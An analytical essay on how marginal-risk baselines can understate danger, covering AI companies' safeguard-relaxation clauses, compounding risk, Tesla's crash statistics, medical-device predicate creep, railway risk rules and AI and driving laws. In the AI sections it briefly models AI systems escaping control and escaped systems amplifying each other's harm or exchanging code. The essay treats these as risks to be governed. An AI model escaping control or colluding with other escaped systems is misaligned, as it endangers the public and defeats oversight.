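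Companies may also be freer to slow down alone than the argument implies. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold after a security breach and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking. This shows that a leading company can pause briefly despite competition, but it is weak evidence about how much a long pause would harm the company.

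### When does a rival's model make safeguards pointless?

To apply such a clause correctly, a company must know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. In their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of these.

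Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company might have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because developers keep some of them secret and different techniques can be equally effective. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, could help, but a reckless competitor is the least likely to cooperate. A company that would save money by judging its rival careless also has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence that way.

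Open-weight models largely avoid these difficulties because competing developers can test them directly, and the models have few hidden safeguards that a tester could underestimate. But even accurate information about a competitor's model doesn't show whether releasing another model would leave the total risk unchanged.

For deliberate misuse, the risk a company adds by dropping its safeguards depends partly on whether criminals know about a rival's unguarded model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and the rival's model could help all of them, but only 60 know about it and can run it. If a company with a famous, easy-to-use chatbot drops its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 60 to as many as 100. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but they expect the move from a closed model to an open one to be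 relatively hard. The argument that dropping safeguards adds little risk is therefore weaker when the rival's model is open, even though that is when companies can best assess it.

The models must also be no more capable together than separately. If one model can do only the first three steps of a five-step task and another only the last three, neither can complete the task alone, but a person using both can. Two models with the same average test score can differ in this way. Williams and colleagues think combining models would probably give attackers some extra benefit, and they cite research showing that people can misuse combinations of models that are individually safe.

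The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year through bad advice. A rival with 10 million users would cause 10 such harms a year. If a company with 100 million users dropped its safeguards too, the total would rise to 110. The argument that dropping safeguards adds little risk when a rival already lacks them therefore fails almost completely for this kind of harm.

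It is also weak for loss of control. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be just under 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would make the total harm greater than the sum of what each would cause alone.

The argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse when an equally capable open-weight model is already well known and easy to run. OpenAI's clause, however, applies to every category of risk the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself. In that category, a careless rival may add to the danger without making anyone else's safeguards less useful.

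### How small increases add up

Even a company that assesses each release perfectly can contribute to a large increase in total risk. Suppose each new model raises that risk by 10% over its level after the previous release. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original.

| Releases | Increase over the previous level | Risk relative to the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
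| 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10% | 6.7 |

If each release raises total risk by 10%, a company whose baseline includes the models already released reports the same 10% every time. But the tenth release adds more than twice as much risk as the first, because it adds 10% of a larger total. A limit of twice the original risk would allow the first seven releases but not the eighth. Ten equal percentage increases would fit under that limit only if each were no more than about 7%.

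*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could produce this kind of exponential growth. Under its recommendations, a developer therefore could not justify an open-weight release just by comparing it with the developer's own previous one. The danger grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raised the total risk by 1% a month, it would more than triple in a year (1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3), even though no company had added more than 1% in any month.

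The limit can also fail if it applies to each release rather than to the increase over time. A 10% limit would block a single model that raises risk by 21%, but a company could reach the same total by releasing two models a week apart, each adding 10% to a baseline that includes the models before it. A limit on the increase per year would treat the two plans alike.

None of these percentages was measured, and the true increases could be much smaller or even negative. If each release raised the risk by 10% and defenders adapted and then cut it by 10%, the combined effect would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the total would fall by 1% per release. A post-AI baseline could hide that fall as easily as a rise, so someone has to keep measuring against the original level to know which is happening.

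### When several models could each cause the same disaster

Some critics reject any use of marginal risk for catastrophes. They point out that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and argue that even if each is responsible for only a third or a tenth of an unacceptable risk of human extinction, that share is still unacceptable. Williams and colleagues make a milder version of the objection. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

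The airline comparison doesn't fit a catastrophe that one AI system is enough to cause. Each airline's crashes add to the total, so one airline's bad record doesn't reduce the harm another would do. But if one AI system causes such a catastrophe, a second can't cause it again. The harm may then be overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without one of its causes.

Suppose each of three companies independently has a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The total risk is 50% with one company, 75% with two, and 87.5% with three. The third company adds 12.5 percentage points, much less than a third of the total. If the models share the same technology and would all fail together or not at all, the risk stays at 50% and the third company adds nothing. The reply to the critics is correct as arithmetic, because dividing the total risk by the number of companies can greatly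 overstate what one of them adds.

The reply matters less when the risks are small and independent. If each company has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the third adds 0.98 points, almost its full risk. Competition could also make the third company's effect larger. If its arrival made all three hurry and raised each one's chance from 50% to 60%, the total risk would be 93.6%, and the third company would have added 18.6 points instead of 12.5.

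When the risks are large, overdetermination makes marginal risk a poor guide to what the companies should do together. In the original example, each of the three can say that the other two already create a 75% risk and that it adds only 12.5 percentage points. Those contributions add up to 37.5 points, but the total risk is 87.5%. No company's assessment includes the other 50 points, because no company can remove them by withdrawing alone. Measuring them requires comparing all three models with a world that has none of them.

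## How can a baseline be chosen to make a system look safe?

When each company measures its risk against the others' models, even an honest calculation can leave out most of the danger. A company can also choose a comparison that flatters its product, or arrive at one by mistake. There are five main ways to do this:

| Problem | How it makes a system look safer | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
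| Unequal exposure | The system does the easy work and people do the hard work | The advantage shrinks when analysts separate easy work from hard |
| Weak comparator | The baseline is older or worse equipped than what the system would replace | A closer comparator exists, and the advantage over it is smaller |
| Different outcomes | The company counts only severe failures for the system but includes milder ones in the baseline | The definitions differ, such as "airbag deployed" and "vehicle towed" |
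| Selective denominator | The company publishes failures without the amount of use, or use without all the failures | The totals cover different dates, fleets or kinds of mile |
| Moving reference point | Each new system has to match only the last one, or the company redefines the baseline | Past figures change, or nobody compares the newest system with the original |

Tesla's published safety comparisons include examples of all five, and some claims against Tesla contain the same errors.

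### The same driving on easier roads

Suppose an AI and human drivers are equally safe. Both have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 per million in cities. The AI does 90% of its driving on highways, while people do 50% of theirs there. Their overall crash rates per million miles are

AI: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

people: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0

The AI looks 40% safer, although it crashes at the same rate as people on each kind of road. An AI that crashed 50% more often than people on both kinds of road would have an overall rate of 1.8 and still look 10% safer. To correct for this, an analyst can apply the AI's rate on each kind of road to the human mix of miles. The equally safe AI then has a rate of 2.0 and the more dangerous one a rate of 3.0.

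In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. According to InsideEVs, the first report gave one crash every 3.35 million miles with Autopilot, one every 1.92 million without it, and a national average of one every 481,000.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's safety reports up to March 2021. In those reports, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower than that of Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. But in a study of 28 vehicles, mostly Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of manual miles. A larger national study found that people crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. When Goodall adjusted both groups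 to the national mix of roads, Autopilot's crash rate was only 10% lower.

He also adjusted for age. Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, and few are very young drivers, who crash the most. Giving Teslas the age mix of all US drivers raised their crash rates by about 11%. The increase was the same for Autopilot and manual driving, so the gap between them did not change, but the adjustment would reduce how much lower Tesla's crash rate looks than the national average.

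The 10% figure is uncertain because it depends on how much more common the crashes Tesla counts, those that set off an airbag or similar restraint, are per mile on city streets than on freeways. In the national study, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, which would leave Autopilot's advantage intact. But that study recorded only about nine such crashes, so Goodall's choice of a broader category was sensible.

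Tesla's later figures give the opposite result. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calculates from them that manually driven Teslas have a major collision rate almost three times as high off highways as on them. With that ratio, Goodall's method puts Autopilot's crash rate about 18% above that of manual driving. Differences in the types of road driven could therefore explain all of Autopilot's apparent advantage.

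A change in road mix can also make a system look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the off-highway share of miles driven with the company's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, rose from 36% to 42% in less than a year. With the invented crash rates above, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by 7%.

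### New cars against old ones

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) works on city streets and highways but still needs an attentive driver. Tesla compares it with the average US vehicle, among other baselines. A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026) found that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old. Many of the older cars lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which reduce crashes whether or not a car can steer itself, so some of the apparent safety benefit of FSD may come from comparing newer cars with older ones.

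Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, uses Tesla's highway figures from November 2025 to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, almost six times as far as the average US vehicle, which went 1.5 million. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 5 million miles, so cars using FSD went only 1.8 times as far as those. The smaller ratio is much closer to what a Tesla owner needs when deciding whether to switch FSD on.

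Tesla calls the comparison with its manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one, but its executives promoted the more flattering comparison with average drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, uses the stricter baseline. According to EVwire, the dashboard's 2025 results for North America show 40% fewer major collisions with FSD on local streets, 45% fewer on highways, 50% fewer on urban roads and 69% fewer on arterial roads. Cars using FSD therefore went between 1.7 and 3.2 times as far between major collisions, well short of the seven times that Tesla had advertised.

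Tesla's dashboard is the best evidence it has published for FSD, but it still doesn't compare driving under the same conditions. Drivers choose when to use the system, and Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. The dashboard also compares a person using FSD with a person driving without it, so it doesn't measure how FSD would perform without supervision.

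### Airbags against tow trucks

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters found that the calculation compared Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with all crashes in the federal data in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also recorded airbag deployments, and when a former NHTSA statistician used those on both sides, the ratio fell from ten to about three, before any correction for roads, drivers or the age of the cars.

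Tesla explains that the tow-away data is the closest match because most crashes in the main federal database are too mild for its purposes and the database of fatal crashes is too narrow. This is a reasonable case for choosing the tow-away data, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in it instead of only those with airbag deployments.

Crashes can also be detected differently for the system and the human baseline. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over but crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's count for FSD omits the crash. Tesla also relies on data sent by its cars to detect crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes where, according to Tesla, the damage was so severe that no data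 arrived. Police would still have recorded those crashes, so they would count in the human baseline.

Mismatched definitions of a crash have also made Tesla look worse. Its robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, over an estimated 800,000 miles, this was about four times the human crash rate by Tesla's benchmark and eight times by NHTSA's. But the NHTSA benchmark covers only crashes reported to the police, while the robotaxi reports include minor contacts, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out.

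EVXL estimates that the robotaxis crashed at about 3.5 times the human rate, after allowing for unreported human crashes. With only 14 crashes to go on, the true figure could be anywhere from about two to six times. The early robotaxis probably crashed more often than human drivers, even with safety monitors on board, but the claim of eight times as often is not credible.

### Miles without crashes, and crashes without miles

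In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its driverless robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" is not a standard crash category, and Motorhead found that Tesla's filings to NHTSA listed about three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Even if "notable" meant a crash with an airbag deployment, the record would be little evidence that the robotaxis were safer than human drivers. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.6 such crashes over that distance, so they would more likely than not have none.

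A crash count without mileage is just as hard to interpret, as with Cruise and Zoox. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in two months involving the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel.

In October 2026, Tesla published its first safety report on its driverless robotaxis. The fleet had driven 3.1 million miles by October 18 with no injuries or airbag deployments, according to a machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 2% chance of avoiding all airbag deployments. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, although the fleet's true airbag deployment rate could still be as high as three-quarters of the human rate.

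The claim of no injuries depends on which incidents are counted. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a filing about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 mph. One rider reported seeking medical care, and the filing lists a minor injury with hospitalisation. If the police never recorded the incident, leaving it out is consistent with a benchmark built from police data. Counting it would still give only one injury crash where human drivers would have had nine.

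Motorhead puts the driverless fleet's total at nearly 2 million miles through September. If both totals are right, the fleet drove more than a third of its miles in the 18 days after September. The fleet may have grown that quickly, or the totals may include different miles.

Based on Motorhead's mileage figure, the 24 driverless crashes Tesla had reported by then work out to about 12 per million miles. Waymo reported roughly 7 per million miles through 2024, under a rule that covered more trivial incidents. Tesla's robotaxis may therefore have more minor crashes per mile than Waymo's, even if serious ones have been rare so far.

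Motorhead also found five crashes, some from before Tesla removed its safety monitors, in which a remote human operator was driving the robotaxi. These crashes belong in an assessment of the whole service, because passengers face that risk too. An assessment of the software alone should exclude them, along with the miles that remote operators drove.

### When the reference point moves

Tesla originally published separate figures for manual driving with and without active safety features. In January 2023, it revised its past reports and put all manual driving into one category. Goodall (2024) recovered the old figures from an internet archive and compared the two versions in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*.

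Revised figures for the 11 quarters up to March 2021 left Autopilot's average crash rate almost unchanged but raised the manual baseline from 49 crashes per 100 million miles, the old figure for cars with active safety features, to 71. This increased Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 62%, even though the old and revised figures covered the same period of driving.

Active safety features are on by default in a Tesla, so the combined baseline should have been close to 49. But in eight of the 11 quarters it was higher than both old figures, which is impossible for a simple average of the two. Tesla said it had removed duplicate crashes and faulty mileage records. Goodall considered other explanations, including missing data, but could not determine what had happened.

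Medical regulators have more experience with baselines that change. Under US 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems* explains that both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise different safety questions.

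The predicate may have qualified in the same way, through an even earlier device. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors across seven generations, and one had 165. Even if each device differs only slightly from its predicate, the last can be very different from the first.

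The best-known failure involved metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearance, through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed a repeat operation within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% within ten years. Comparing the hip with that absolute limit revealed the problem without reference to earlier devices, but only after thousands of people had received the implant.

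Evidence on how often such chains go wrong is limited. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that its maker has recalled. This is a poor measure of drift, because a recall may concern a fault that the new device doesn't share, and a device can drift a long way from predicates that were never recalled.

In 2016, the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, so manufacturers must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Its 2023 draft guidance advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The guidance should remove some of the worst predicates, but it doesn't require anyone to compare the newest device with the original.

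The standard in non-inferiority drug trials can drift in a similar way, because each trial allows a small loss of effectiveness. Statisticians call this biocreep. Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients and the standard drug cures 80%. A new drug passes its trial if it is at most 10 percentage points worse than the last, and each new drug is 5 points worse. After six replacements, the standard drug cures 50% of patients, no better than the placebo, even though every drug passed its trial.

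This sequence is very unlikely. If a trial is large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, a drug that is 5 points worse has only about a 37% chance. The chance of six such drugs passing in a row is about 0.2%. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) likewise found in simulations that biocreep was rare unless the older drug's effect changed between trials, as might happen when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Simulations can't show how often biocreep has happened in practice, but they suggest that an outdated estimate of the older drug's benefit is a greater danger than the margin alone.

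FDA guidance is meant to prevent biocreep by tying the margin to the older drug's benefit over a placebo, usually by requiring the new drug to keep a substantial part of that benefit. This works best if the requirement is based on the original drug's benefit. In the example, requiring every drug to keep at least half of the original 30-point benefit would stop the decline at a 65% cure rate. If each new drug had to keep only half of the latest drug's benefit, the decline could continue.

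### Error or manipulation?

A misleading comparison doesn't prove that a company meant to mislead. Stronger evidence would be that the company knew of a fairer baseline and rejected it after seeing the results, or kept using a comparison after learning it was wrong.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that because airbag figures were available in the same federal data, Tesla "may have intentionally chosen" the misleading comparison. Most of Tesla's choices favour FSD, and the company was still using the tow-away comparison in May 2026, six months after Koopman publicly criticised it.

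However, Tesla discloses the five-second window and the source of its baseline, which let critics find the problems. When it removed Autopilot's highway-heavy mileage from the comparison in November 2025, its headline claim fell from ten times safer to about seven times safer. The evidence points more to carelessness that benefited the company than to fraud. The journalists who compared robotaxi scrapes with police-reported crashes made a similar mistake, probably unintentionally.

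### Defences and their limits

The most useful defence is for a company to choose the baseline, its date and the outcome to measure before seeing the results, so that it can't try several comparisons and publish the most favourable one. But a company can still commit in advance to a bad baseline, and a good one can become outdated. If the company has to change its method, it should publish results from both methods for the same period so that readers can see the effect of the change.

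Matching exposure removes measured differences, such as road type, but not unrecorded ones, such as whether a driver switched FSD off because the traffic looked dangerous. A carmaker could avoid this problem by making FSD unavailable on randomly chosen days and comparing all crashes on those days with all crashes on the others. This would measure the effect of offering FSD, including any crashes that follow a handover to the driver.

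Absolute figures make a weak baseline easier to notice. In Tesla's highway figures, cars using FSD had about 11 major collisions per 100 million miles, manually driven Teslas had 20, and average vehicles had 67. Cars using FSD therefore had about 9 fewer collisions per 100 million miles than manually driven Teslas and 56 fewer than average vehicles. But absolute figures depend on an accurate count, and these omit crashes that Tesla's sensors missed.

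An outsider who builds the benchmark, as IIHS did for Waymo, has less reason to flatter the company. An independent comparison can still be flawed, though, and IIHS needed Waymo's mileage data. NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to rank companies. The senators want the order to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and the methods behind their public safety claims. These disclosures would make most of the errors in Tesla's comparisons much easier to find, if someone also audited the figures.

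The main defence against a moving reference point is to compare each new system with the original, so that successive increases in risk are counted together, but this becomes harder over time. Manufacturers stop selling the original device, doctors can't ethically give a placebo to patients who need an effective drug, and roads and cars change. The comparison then depends on old records and on assumptions about how the original would perform today.

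## Which laws and standards already use such a comparison?

US law lets a manufacturer justify a new medical device by comparing it with an old one, through 510(k) clearance. European railway engineers also compare new systems with existing ones, but some of their rules limit risk in other ways.

### Three rules for one railway

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, according to Williams and colleagues. "Globally" means overall, so a new train may be worse on one hazard if it makes up for this on others.

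The European rail standard EN 50126 describes minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a principle that limits the risk to each person. Its baseline is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, the standard's figure for natural deaths among children aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die. A single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, a railway must keep adding safety measures until the next one isn't worth its cost. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), a paper on railway risk, describes the usual test as whether the cost outweighs the achievable improvement in safety. British law is stricter and excuses a railway from adding a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

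Suppose a city wants to replace an old metro line with a driverless one. The old line has 100,000 regular passengers, and an average of three of them die on it each year. Engineers expect two deaths a year on the new line. Platform doors would cost €1 million a year and prevent an average of one death every two years. The regulator values preventing a death at €3 million.

| Rule | Test | Without doors: 2 deaths a year | With doors: 1.5 deaths a year |
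|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | No more than the old line's 3 deaths a year | Pass | Pass |
| MEM | No more than 1 death a year per 100,000 passengers | Fail | Fail |
| ALARP | No worthwhile measure left to add | Fail, because the doors cost €1 million and are worth €1.5 million | Pass, if nothing else is worth its cost |

Suppose the only other possible improvement is new signalling, which would cost €40 million and prevent another half a death a year. That is €80 million per death prevented, so ALARP would not require it. MEM would keep the line closed until the city paid for the signalling, even if passengers meanwhile had to ride the old trains, which kill more people. GAMAB would have allowed the new trains without the doors, although the doors are cheap for the safety they add.

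The verdicts also depend on facts unrelated to the new trains. If the old line had killed only one passenger a year, the new one would fail GAMAB. If the same two deaths were spread over 400,000 passengers, each person's risk would be half the MEM limit, so the line would pass. If the city had no metro before, applying GAMAB would require a comparable line elsewhere.

ALARP is an absolute rule in that it needs no older system for comparison, but it still depends on a difference in risk. Jack (2017), in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, explains that the test looks at how a safety measure changes collective risk, which means comparing the same railway with and without the measure. An AI company makes a similar argument when it drops a safeguard because a rival's model has made the safeguard useless, though usually no regulator checks its figures.

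The European Commission's regulation on rail risk assessment lets railways justify a significant change by following established codes of practice, comparing it with similar parts of the railway, or estimating the risk explicitly. An explicit estimate can use ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) or MEM (minimum endogenous mortality), according to Global Railway Review.

The regulation also requires a railway, when deciding whether a change is significant enough for a full assessment, to count it together with all safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the last full assessment. Several small changes can therefore trigger an assessment that none of them would have triggered alone. A similar rule for AI would catch some of the gradual increase in risk that can occur when each model is compared only with the one before.

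### Which human driver?

Laws on automated driving usually compare the vehicle with a human driver, but they differ on what kind of driver to use and how a manufacturer shows that its vehicle is good enough.

| Standard | Reference driver | How manufacturers show compliance | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Human drivers in general | It set no test | Nothing directly, because its rules were advice |
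| UN Regulation 157, 2020 | An attentive driver with fixed reaction times | Tests and an audit of the design | No approval for sale |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | A careful and competent driver | Assessment before authorisation, then monitoring | The government can refuse, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| UN rules on automated driving, 2026 | A competent and careful driver | A safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | No approval, or whatever national law provides |
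| US federal vehicle law | None | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Recalls and fines |

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, instead says that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than people do. The commission set a condition for permission, whereas the summary gives a reason to promote the technology and counts accidents rather than harm. A fleet with 10% fewer accidents but twice as many deaths would satisfy the summary's version and probably fail the commission's.

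The commission did not say how large the improvement should be or how anyone should measure it. EU approval rules from 2022 give an indicative limit for driverless vehicles of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it met this limit. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, far too many to drive before a launch.

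### A driver defined in fractions of a second

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its guidance uses a model of a human driver to define "preventable". When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g.

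Suppose the other car is going 20 km/h slower. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the two cars reach the same speed. If the other car cuts in more than 10 metres ahead, the model driver avoids a collision, so the automated system must too. If it cuts in 5 metres ahead, the model driver crashes, so a crash by the system does not count as a failure under the regulation.

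This is the most exact of the driving standards, and engineers can check it on a test track. But it leaves out much of what careful drivers do. The model starts only when the other car begins to move across, so it doesn't account for whether a careful person would already have slowed down or left more room. Waymo's comparison after its car hit a child in Santa Monica had the same limitation. A second model, which the UN added in 2022, partly addresses this by including gentle braking before a situation becomes critical.

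### Two tests in the UK Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024, allows a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an "acceptably low risk" of traffic offences. Ministers must follow a statement of principles when deciding what is acceptable. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires these principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

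The principles' second aim is a marginal-risk test for the whole country, under which road safety in Great Britain must be better with automated vehicles than it would otherwise be. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes this aim in full.

A vehicle can meet one aim without the other. The robotaxi in the earlier invented example injured seven people per million trips, compared with ten for average drivers and five for careful ones, so it would meet the second aim but not the first. Now suppose it improves to five injuries per million trips. It replaces a million trips by average drivers, but its low fares also lead people to take 1.5 million trips they would not otherwise have taken. Total injuries rise from 10 to 12.5 even though each trip is as safe as one with a careful driver, so the robotaxi now meets the first aim but not the second.

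The Act requires both aims, which makes it stricter than the German commission's rule. However, the aims apply to the drafting of the principles, and the Act sets no crash rate for a vehicle to beat. In its 2025 call for evidence, the government was still asking how to describe the standard and measure performance, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that ministers began consulting on draft principles in June 2026. The detailed regulations are due by the second half of 2027, so the "careful and competent" driver does not yet have a settled definition.

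Careful drivers' crash rate will be hard to measure because nobody records their mileage separately. Regulators could instead model a careful driver's behaviour, as Regulation 157 does, or set a target below the average crash rate. A target covers every situation, including those nobody thought to put in a model, but it is harder to test because checking it takes a lot of driving.

### The UN's new global rules

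On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft, as the same outlet described it, required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The first condition matters in situations that people handle badly, because even a system that matches a good driver might pose an unreasonable risk there.

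UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials in real traffic, and must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that companies need audited safety management and must keep monitoring their vehicles and reporting their performance. Monitoring is essential because tests before approval can't cover enough miles to compare deaths.

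The rules take two legal forms. UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The parallel global technical regulation also covers countries with other systems, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put the global regulation into effect through its own rule-making. US support for the text therefore doesn't by itself bind an American robotaxi company.

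In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Those standards do not compare vehicles with a reference driver. However, a manufacturer can seek an exemption from them, for instance to sell a car without a steering wheel. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. This test is much like GAMAB, but it compares the vehicle with other vehicles, not with their drivers.

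In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, as drafted in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would raise the yearly limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 per manufacturer. With the higher limit, an error in the comparison could affect far more vehicles.

### California and New York leave AI out of the baseline

Laws on advanced AI models don't use a human benchmark like the careful driver. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful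 human oversight, or escapes control.

The definition then excludes the risk from information that a model gives out if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. The risk therefore doesn't count if a textbook contains the same information, but it does if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

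The baseline therefore excludes AI models, including open-weight ones, so a developer can't use one model's release to discount the danger of the next. But the baseline can change over time, unlike a comparison with the technology of 2021 or 2023. If somebody uses a chatbot to write a dangerous guide and posts it on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. The more AI-written text people publish, the more information this reading would exclude from a model's added risk.

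The exception also covers only information. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial could find instructions online, but many could not make them work. A model that explains from a photograph why an experiment failed gives help that no web page contains in a substantially similar form. The exception does not cover that help, or the risks of models hacking on their own or escaping control.

California requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so developers choose their own thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves AI out of the baseline, but the law does not forbid a framework that relaxes safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. If adding such a clause is a material change, the developer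 must publish its reasons within 30 days. This duty might not apply when a developer uses a clause it already has, because the framework does not change.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Violations include failing to follow the company's own framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company whose baseline made its model's added risk look small could therefore face penalties if its published claims were misleading, but not simply because the model was dangerous.

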